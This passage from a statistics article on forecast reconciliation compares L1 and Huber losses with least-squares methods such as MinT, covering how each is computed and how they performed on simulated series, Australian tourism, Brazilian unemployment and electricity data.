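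The other way, Huber's proposal 2, sets the scale so that the capped changes have the average square that normal errors would have. It divides by the number of aggregated series, which is only five in the electricity hierarchy, so the scale is large. With a factor of 1.345, a least-squares change exceeds the threshold only if its square is more than about half of the sum of all squared changes. This probably explains why this version had the same accuracy as OLS in all of Franca Lila's first set of electricity tests. If no changes exceed the threshold, a robust method is the same as least squares, so a forecaster who uses one should count how many do.

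### Computing the solution

L1 reconciliation is a linear programme, like least absolute deviations regression. It splits the change to each forecast into a downward part $u_i$ and an upward part $v_i$, and minimises $\sum_i w_i(u_i+v_i)$ subject to $\hat{y}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}b_j + u_i - v_i$, with $u_i$ and $v_i$ non-negative. Requiring each $b_j$ to be at least zero rules out negative sales forecasts.

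Franca Lila solves it with a variant of the Barrodale–Roberts simplex algorithm for least-absolute-deviations regression. The regression has one row per series, so it is far smaller than the one for problem (c), which has one row per series per simulated draw. Any median regression program that accepts weights and can omit the intercept will also work. Because a simplex search ends at a corner of the set of solutions, it typically puts the whole change on one sibling when siblings tie.

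Wang and colleagues use a reweighting scheme instead, and report that it is faster than the simplex method and better suited to large hierarchies. It approximates the absolute value by a quadratic curve around the current solution. Each step is then a least-squares reconciliation in which a diagonal matrix $D$ adjusts the weights:

1. Start from forecasts of zero for every series.
2. Compute each series' change from its base forecast, divided by its standard deviation.
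3. Put the sizes of these changes on the diagonal of $D$.
4. Reconcile by least squares with $W^{1/2}DW^{1/2}$ in place of $W$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no forecast changes by as much as 0.0001, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

If the series' errors are uncorrelated and there is only one gap, a round amounts to multiplying each change by its series' standard deviation and rescaling the changes so that they close the gap again. For the bakery with standard deviations of 4, 3 and 1, the forecasts develop as follows:

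| Round | Total | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.21 | 55.17 | 31.03 |
| 2 | 84.62 | 54.33 | 30.29 |
| 3 | 83.55 | 53.47 | 30.08 |
| 10 | 80.55 | 50.55 | 30.00 |
| Limit | 80 | 50 | 30 |

North's change shrinks relative to the total's by a factor of 3/4 each round. If the standard deviations were 4 and 3.99, the factor would be 0.9975, and the program would stop after 1,000 rounds with North's forecast still changed by about 0.8 loaves. Stopping early is harmless here because the loss is almost the same, but the forecasts are not the exact solution. Volz and colleagues point out that reweighting does not guarantee an exact answer in regression.

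When solutions tie, the result depends on the starting point. With equal weights and a start from zero, the scheme splits the bakery's gap in proportion to the base forecasts, giving 88.89, 55.56 and 33.33, and stays there. If it started from the OLS forecasts of 93.33, 56.67 and 36.67, it would stay at those instead. In the sibling example, the clerk typed 40 for product 1, and the forecast for product 2 is 20. Starting from zero keeps the two changes in the ratio 40 to 20, so the scheme ends at 20 and 10, whereas a simplex search would give either 10 and 20 or 40 and −10.

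A forecaster who wants a result that doesn't depend on the program can solve the problem twice. The first run finds the smallest loss, and the second finds the forecasts with the smallest sum of squared changes among those with that loss. For the siblings, this gives 25 and 5. This method is a convention for sharing out an unknown mistake and provides no evidence about which product's forecast is wrong.

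Division by zero is a problem here, as it was in regression. At an L1 solution most changes are zero, so most entries of $D$ are zero and the matrix has no inverse. Wang and colleagues tried two remedies, adding a tiny constant to each entry and using Huber's loss with a threshold of 0.0001 standard deviations. They found almost the same accuracy with both and chose Huber's loss. With weights that need no covariances, the L1 version took under 2 milliseconds on average in their simulations of 13 series. In their larger hierarchies it took three or four times as long as MinT.

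### Why a full covariance matrix is hard to combine with L1

MinT uses the covariances between the errors of different series, and it seems natural to use them in L1 reconciliation too. Wang and colleagues do this by multiplying the base forecasts by $W^{-1/2}$, the inverse of a square root of the error covariance matrix, and summing the absolute changes in the transformed numbers. If $W$ is diagonal, each transformed number is one base forecast divided by the standard deviation of its error. Otherwise, each is a mixture of several forecasts, and a change of zero in a mixture does not mean that any base forecast stays the same.

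Take the bakery with variances of 16, 9 and 1, and a covariance of 10 between the errors of the total and of North. If $c_T$ and $c_N$ are the changes to those two forecasts, counted as negative when a forecast falls, the method penalises

$$|0.381\,c_T - 0.244\,c_N| + |0.552\,c_N - 0.244\,c_T| + |c_S|.$$

The solution that minimizes the loss makes the last two terms zero. It lowers the total from 100 to 64.17 and North from 50 to 34.17, and keeps South at 30. The new total is hard to explain because it is below both the direct forecast of 100 and the sum of the branch forecasts, 80.

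A covariance matrix also has many square roots. Switching between them only rotates the transformed numbers. This leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so squared error gives the same answer with every root, but it changes the sum of their absolute values. The table compares the symmetric square root, used above, with triangular ones, which standardise the series one after another.

| Loss and square root | Total | North | South |
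|---|---|---|---|
| L1, symmetric | 64.17 | 34.17 | 30 |
| L1, triangular, starting with the total | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| L1, triangular, starting with North | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| L2, any of the three | 80 | 46.67 | 33.33 |

The data give no reason to prefer one root over another, so the L1 forecasts depend on a choice the software makes without most users knowing. An unreliable estimate of $W$ makes the problem worse, because its errors affect every mixture. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, L1 with the full covariance matrix was far less accurate than the unreconciled base forecasts, and it took about 30 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for L1 with equal weights. They conclude that with a robust loss there is little need for a complicated covariance design.

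## How the two kinds of reconciliation compare in tests

In small examples, L1 reconciliation protects good forecasts from a single bad one, but these examples don't show whether it makes real forecasts more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated series and on Australian tourism. Franca Lila and co-authors tested it on Brazilian electricity consumption, and tested a version with Huber's loss on Brazilian unemployment. Both teams had proposed the methods they tested. They report accuracy relative to the unreconciled base forecasts, so a negative percentage or a ratio below 1 means an improvement.

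### Series that are always erratic

Wang and colleagues simulated nine bottom series in three groups, which with the group totals and the overall total make 13 series. In each of 1,000 runs they fitted ARIMA models to 180 periods and forecast the next 12. Six bottom series had normal random errors. The other three had errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, which was one of the following:

- a mixture in which one error in ten has three times the usual standard deviation
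- Student's t with three degrees of freedom
- the Cauchy distribution, where a single error can be larger than all the others combined

The table gives the change in RMSE over all 12 horizons. "Healthy" series are those with normal errors.

| Method | Healthy series, mixture | Healthy series, Student's t | Healthy series, Cauchy | All series, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS (L2, equal weights) | −0.5% | −0.9% | +19.0% | −0.7% |
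| L2, variance scaling | −1.4% | −1.5% | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| MinT with shrinkage | −1.9% | −1.7% | −1.1% | −0.8% |
| L1, equal weights | −2.1% | −2.2% | −1.2% | −1.4% |
| L1, variance scaling | −0.8% | −0.7% | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| Huber, equal weights | −0.6% | −1.0% | +12.3% | −0.9% |
| Bottom-up | −0.8% | −0.7% | −0.6% | −0.6% |

OLS made the forecasts of the healthy series 19% worse when the other three had Cauchy errors. Its guarantee still holds because it covers the sum of squared errors over all series. The RMSE of the healthy series rose by 0.21, while that of the erratic group fell by 0.37 from a starting value about forty times as large.

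L1 with equal weights and L2 with variance scaling both prevented this damage, and their results differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The past errors of an erratic series have a large variance, so variance scaling makes that series absorb most of any gap. Huber's loss with equal weights gave little protection. Its threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of past errors, which Cauchy errors inflate, so it probably treated many extreme changes as ordinary ones.

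With the two milder distributions, L1 with equal weights did best and MinT with shrinkage was close behind. Variance-scaled L1 was almost the same as bottom-up, because its weights on the bottom series outweigh those on the totals above them.

The size of L1's lead with Cauchy errors is uncertain. For all series together, the main results show error reductions of 1.4% for L1 with equal weights and 1.2% for variance-scaled L2. An appendix by the same researchers gives 4.3% and 2.6% for the same design. A few very large errors dominate such averages.

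Wang and colleagues also varied the share of erratic bottom series from 10% to 90% in a hierarchy of 36 series. Equal-weight L1's lead grew with that share, while the other methods' results barely changed. In hierarchies with up to 120 bottom series, 40% of them erratic, equal-weight L1 again had the largest gains for the totals and for the hierarchy as a whole. At the bottom level, reconciliation of any kind helped little, and sometimes made the forecasts worse, when there were 60 or fewer bottom series.

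All three heavy-tailed distributions are symmetric, so the mean and median of each error are equal, except for the Cauchy distribution, which has a median but no mean. The simulations therefore cannot show how the methods compare when sales are skewed and the mean and median differ.

### What L1 costs when all errors are normal

Robust methods usually lose some accuracy on clean data. Wang and colleagues measured this loss in hierarchies with 10 to 50 bottom series, all with normal errors. The table shows the change in RMSE over the whole hierarchy.

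| Bottom series | Horizon | OLS | MinT with shrinkage | L1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 period | −0.6% | −0.9% | −1.0% |
| 10 | 1 to 12 periods | −1.3% | −2.6% | −2.5% |
| 30 | 1 period | −0.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 30 | 1 to 12 periods | −0.8% | −2.2% | −2.4% |
| 50 | 1 period | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.8% |
| 50 | 1 to 12 periods | −0.6% | −2.3% | −2.3% |

For the two larger hierarchies, MinT was better than L1 by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points one period ahead. Over 12 periods the two methods were about equal, and both were well ahead of OLS. L1 therefore lost almost no accuracy in these tests, even though in theory least squares is better for normal errors. That theory applies when the forecaster knows the right weights, and here they had to be estimated.

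Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues repeated the test in a smaller hierarchy of nine series, using random errors of five sizes, with standard deviations from 0.5 to 3. Changing the error size should only rescale the series and leave the percentages unchanged, so these are in effect five runs of one experiment. Over 12 periods, equal-weight L1 reduced forecast error by 0.42% to 0.72%, and variance-scaled L2 by 0.45% to 0.65%. L1 was ahead in four of the five runs, but by an average of only 0.06 percentage points.

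Since L2 tended to do better at short horizons and L1 at long ones, the researchers also averaged the two sets of reconciled forecasts, giving L1 more weight as the horizon lengthened. Averaging added little. In the mixture simulation, with all series weighted equally, the average reduced the RMSE over 12 periods by 2.23%, compared with 2.24% for L1 alone. One period ahead, the average reduced it by 0.92% and L1 alone by 0.86%.

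### Australian tourism with two sets of base forecasts

For a test on real data, Wang and colleagues used the number of nights that Australians spent away from home each month from 1998 to 2016. The hierarchy has 105 distinct series, from the national total through states and zones to 76 regions. The researchers fitted their models to the first 96 months, forecast the next 12, then added a month and repeated. They did this once with exponential smoothing and once with ARIMA.

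| Base forecasts | Level | Months ahead | OLS | L2, variance scaling | MinT with shrinkage | L1, equal weights | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Australia | 1 | −0.5% | +1.5% | −6.3% | −1.6% | +3.1% |
| Exponential smoothing | Australia | 1 to 12 | −0.4% | −1.3% | +7.1% | −1.7% | −0.7% |
| Exponential smoothing | Regions | 1 | −1.3% | −1.7% | −11.4% | −5.0% | 0% |
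| Exponential smoothing | Regions | 1 to 12 | −1.1% | −1.7% | −0.1% | −5.1% | 0% |
| ARIMA | Australia | 1 | −3.5% | −13.9% | −18.6% | −11.7% | −11.8% |
| ARIMA | Australia | 1 to 12 | −0.6% | −2.8% | −10.0% | −1.8% | −2.4% |
| ARIMA | Regions | 1 | +4.9% | −0.4% | −9.2% | +4.3% | 0% |
| ARIMA | Regions | 1 to 12 | +0.8% | −0.6% | −7.8% | +1.0% | 0% |

With exponential smoothing, the best method depended on the horizon. MinT with shrinkage was clearly best one month ahead, but over the full year it made national forecasts 7% worse and state forecasts 11% worse. L1 with equal weights improved forecasts at every level over the full year, most of all for the regions. A likely reason is that MinT estimates its covariances from one-month-ahead errors and assumes they apply to every horizon, while equal weights don't depend on that assumption.

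With ARIMA forecasts, MinT with shrinkage was the most accurate method at every level and horizon reported. L1 with equal weights made the regional forecasts slightly worse. The researchers conclude that their robust approach performs better at medium and long horizons, but for tourism this holds only for the exponential smoothing forecasts.

A forecaster can choose the base model as well as the reconciliation method. Over the full year, ARIMA with MinT had a national RMSE 10% lower than exponential smoothing with equal-weight L1, and a state RMSE 13% lower. Before reconciliation, the two sets of national forecasts had differed by less than 2%. For these data, ARIMA with MinT was the best choice, even though L1 did better on the exponential smoothing forecasts.

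MinT's success may not carry over to other samples. Nguyen and colleagues also reconciled ARIMA forecasts of monthly Australian tourism, with a slightly different hierarchy, and MinT with shrinkage raised the national mean squared error by 16%. The two studies used similar data but found opposite effects on the national forecast, so neither is a reliable guide to how MinT would perform on a retailer's sales.

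The gains of equal-weight L1 may also depend on how the program breaks ties. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues tends to change large regions more than small ones, much as sensible weights would. A simplex program could produce more or less accurate forecasts.

### How covariances and weights changed the tourism results

L1 reconciliation with a shrunken covariance matrix penalises combinations of several series' changes. It was by far the worst method in the tourism test. With exponential smoothing forecasts, it raised the national RMSE by 132% one month ahead and by 180% over the full year. MinT, which used the same matrix, lowered the national RMSE by 6% one month ahead.

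Variance-scaled L1 and bottom-up gave nearly the same results. One month ahead, L1 raised the national RMSE by 3.08% and bottom-up raised it by 3.07%. Over the full year, both lowered it by 0.67%. The researchers also split each region's trips by purpose, such as holiday or business, which gave 525 series. This put more totals above each bottom series, but the two methods' changes in national RMSE still differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

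Least squares can also perform badly with a poorly estimated covariance matrix. In the 525-series hierarchy, MinT with the full matrix raised the national RMSE by 194% one month ahead. The test started with only 96 months of data, far too few for so many series. Even in the 105-series hierarchy, MinT with the full matrix raised the national RMSE by 4% with one R package and by 118% with another. The two packages agreed when they used shrinkage.

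### Unemployment in Brazil with Huber's loss

In *Forecasting unemployment in Brazil*, Lila, Meira and Oliveira (2022) tested Huber's loss with equal weights on two official surveys. One has 19 monthly series on unemployed people in six metropolitan areas, split by sex, from March 2002 to February 2016. The other has 33 quarterly series for Brazil, its five regions, its 26 states and the Federal District, from 2012 to 2019.

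The researchers tested forecasts up to six months ahead over the last 24 months of the first survey, and up to four quarters ahead over the last 12 quarters of the second. They divided each series' error after reconciliation by its error before, and took the geometric mean of these ratios over all series. The table gives the ratios for the MAE. The Huber column shows the version that sets its scale from the median change, which makes it behave much like L1.

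| Data and base forecasts | Horizon | OLS | L2, variance scaling | MinT with shrinkage | Huber, equal weights | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, exponential smoothing | 1 month | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 1.008 |
| Monthly, exponential smoothing | 6 months | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1.005 |
| Monthly, ARIMA | 1 month | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.976 | 1.009 |
| Monthly, ARIMA | 6 months | 1.153 | 1.011 | 1.101 | 1.059 | 0.981 |
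| Quarterly, exponential smoothing | 1 quarter | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.880 | 0.970 | 1.019 |
| Quarterly, exponential smoothing | 4 quarters | 1.153 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.949 | 1.011 |

OLS and the Huber method both give every series the same weight, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. Four quarters ahead, OLS raised the average relative MAE by 15%, while the Huber method lowered it by 5%. OLS does not adjust for state size, and the geometric mean counts every series equally, so the accuracy OLS loses on small states has a large effect on the average.

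Four quarters ahead, L2 with variance scaling scored 0.954 and the Huber method 0.949. As in the Cauchy simulation, choosing better weights and choosing a more robust loss solved much the same problem. MinT with shrinkage did far better than the other methods one quarter ahead, despite starting with only 20 quarters of data for 33 series. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* similarly found in simulations that MinT was robust even on extremely short series.

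For the monthly ARIMA forecasts six months ahead, only bottom-up improved on the base forecasts overall. The bottom-level forecasts for men and women in each city were already better than the information that reconciliation brought down from the totals. Bottom-up's gain came from the upper levels, where it lowered the MAE for the total of the six metropolitan areas by 18%. The Huber method lowered that MAE by 9% but raised the bottom-level MAE by 7.5%.

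Lila and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance by ranking ten methods at each horizon and comparing their average ranks. The Huber method was significantly better than two top-down methods, which split a forecast of the total by historical shares. But with ten methods and six horizons, two average ranks must be about 5.5 places apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. The test can therefore detect a very poor method, but it is unlikely to distinguish the Huber method from MinT.

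Some versions of Huber reconciliation had the same accuracy as OLS in practice. In the quarterly data, the version that sets the scale with Huber's proposal 2 matched OLS to three decimals at every level and horizon. In the tourism test with exponential smoothing, the equal-weight version matched it to two decimals throughout. In both tests, reconciliation evidently almost never changed the forecasts enough to reach the thresholds where Huber's loss switches from quadratic to linear.

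### Electricity consumption with unweighted L1

Franca Lila's 2023 electricity study in *Energy* tested L1 itself, with equal weights, on 25 monthly series. As in the tourism study, the most accurate method depended on the base forecasts. With exponential smoothing over three months, L1 had an average relative MAE of 0.932, compared with 0.992 for MinT and 1.067 for OLS. With seasonal ARIMA models over four months, MinT had the lowest average, 0.986, compared with 0.999 for L1.

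L1's 6% advantage over MinT in the exponential smoothing test is among its largest in these studies. But a three-month window gives only three errors per series, and errors in neighbouring months and related series tend to be correlated. Franca Lila also ran tests from successive starting dates and concludes that L1 was more accurate than its rivals in several set-ups, though not in the seasonal ARIMA test.

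This study used a simplex method, which can break ties differently from Wang and colleagues' program, so the two teams did not test exactly the same procedure.

### Does the loss matter more than the weights?

Across these studies, equal-weight L1 was usually better than equal-weight L2. Against L2 with variance scaling or a shrunken covariance matrix, its advantage was often a few percent or less, and it lost in many of the tests. Its largest improvement over OLS in the healthy simulated series, from +19.0% to −1.2%, shrinks to almost nothing against variance-scaled L2.

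Much of L1's appeal is therefore that it works reasonably well without estimated weights. This helps with new products, or after a change in the forecasting system, when there are no relevant past errors. Structural scaling also needs no history, but in the Cauchy simulation it made the healthy series' forecasts 10% worse because it doesn't account for which bottom series are erratic.

The choice of score may also affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues scored every forecast by RMSE, but in the unemployment tests the better method sometimes depended on whether the measure used squared or absolute errors. For monthly exponential smoothing forecasts four months ahead, MinT had the lowest relative MSE, 0.974 against 0.983 for the Huber method, but the Huber method had the lower relative MAE, 0.989 against 0.990. Neither team tested how reconciliation affects medians of strongly skewed sales.

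Wang and colleagues also left two strong competitors out of their comparisons. They tested their method against MinT and bottom-up, but not against the worst-case method of Aikawa and colleagues or the penalised regression of Nguyen and colleagues, which beat MinT on tourism data. Other researchers could run these comparisons, since the tourism data are public and Wang and colleagues have released their code as an R package.

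### Rare mistakes in good series

The simulations also omit the case that suits L1 best, in which a typing mistake or a failed data feed ruins one forecast in a series that has always been reliable. Variance scaling can't detect this from past errors, so least squares spreads the mistake over the other series. The erratic series in the simulations were erratic throughout, so variance scaling could use their past errors to identify the less reliable forecasts.

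A rough calculation shows how rare such mistakes would have to be for OLS to remain the better choice. Take the earlier example of four products, two groups and a total, and suppose the ordinary errors in all seven base forecasts are independent, with a standard deviation of 2. OLS then leaves an expected sum of squared errors of 16. Suppose L1 leaves 50% more, 24, because it averages out less of the ordinary noise. A clerk's mistake of 30 units in a group's forecast adds 429 to the sum under OLS and very little under L1. One such mistake in about 54 sets of forecasts would cancel the advantage of OLS.

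The extra 8 is an assumption, and an automatic check could catch many mistakes before reconciliation. A forecaster can estimate both numbers from a year of past base forecasts by multiplying one randomly chosen forecast by ten in a small share of the periods, then reconciling with each method. They can repeat the test without the planted mistakes to measure how much accuracy L1 loses in ordinary use.
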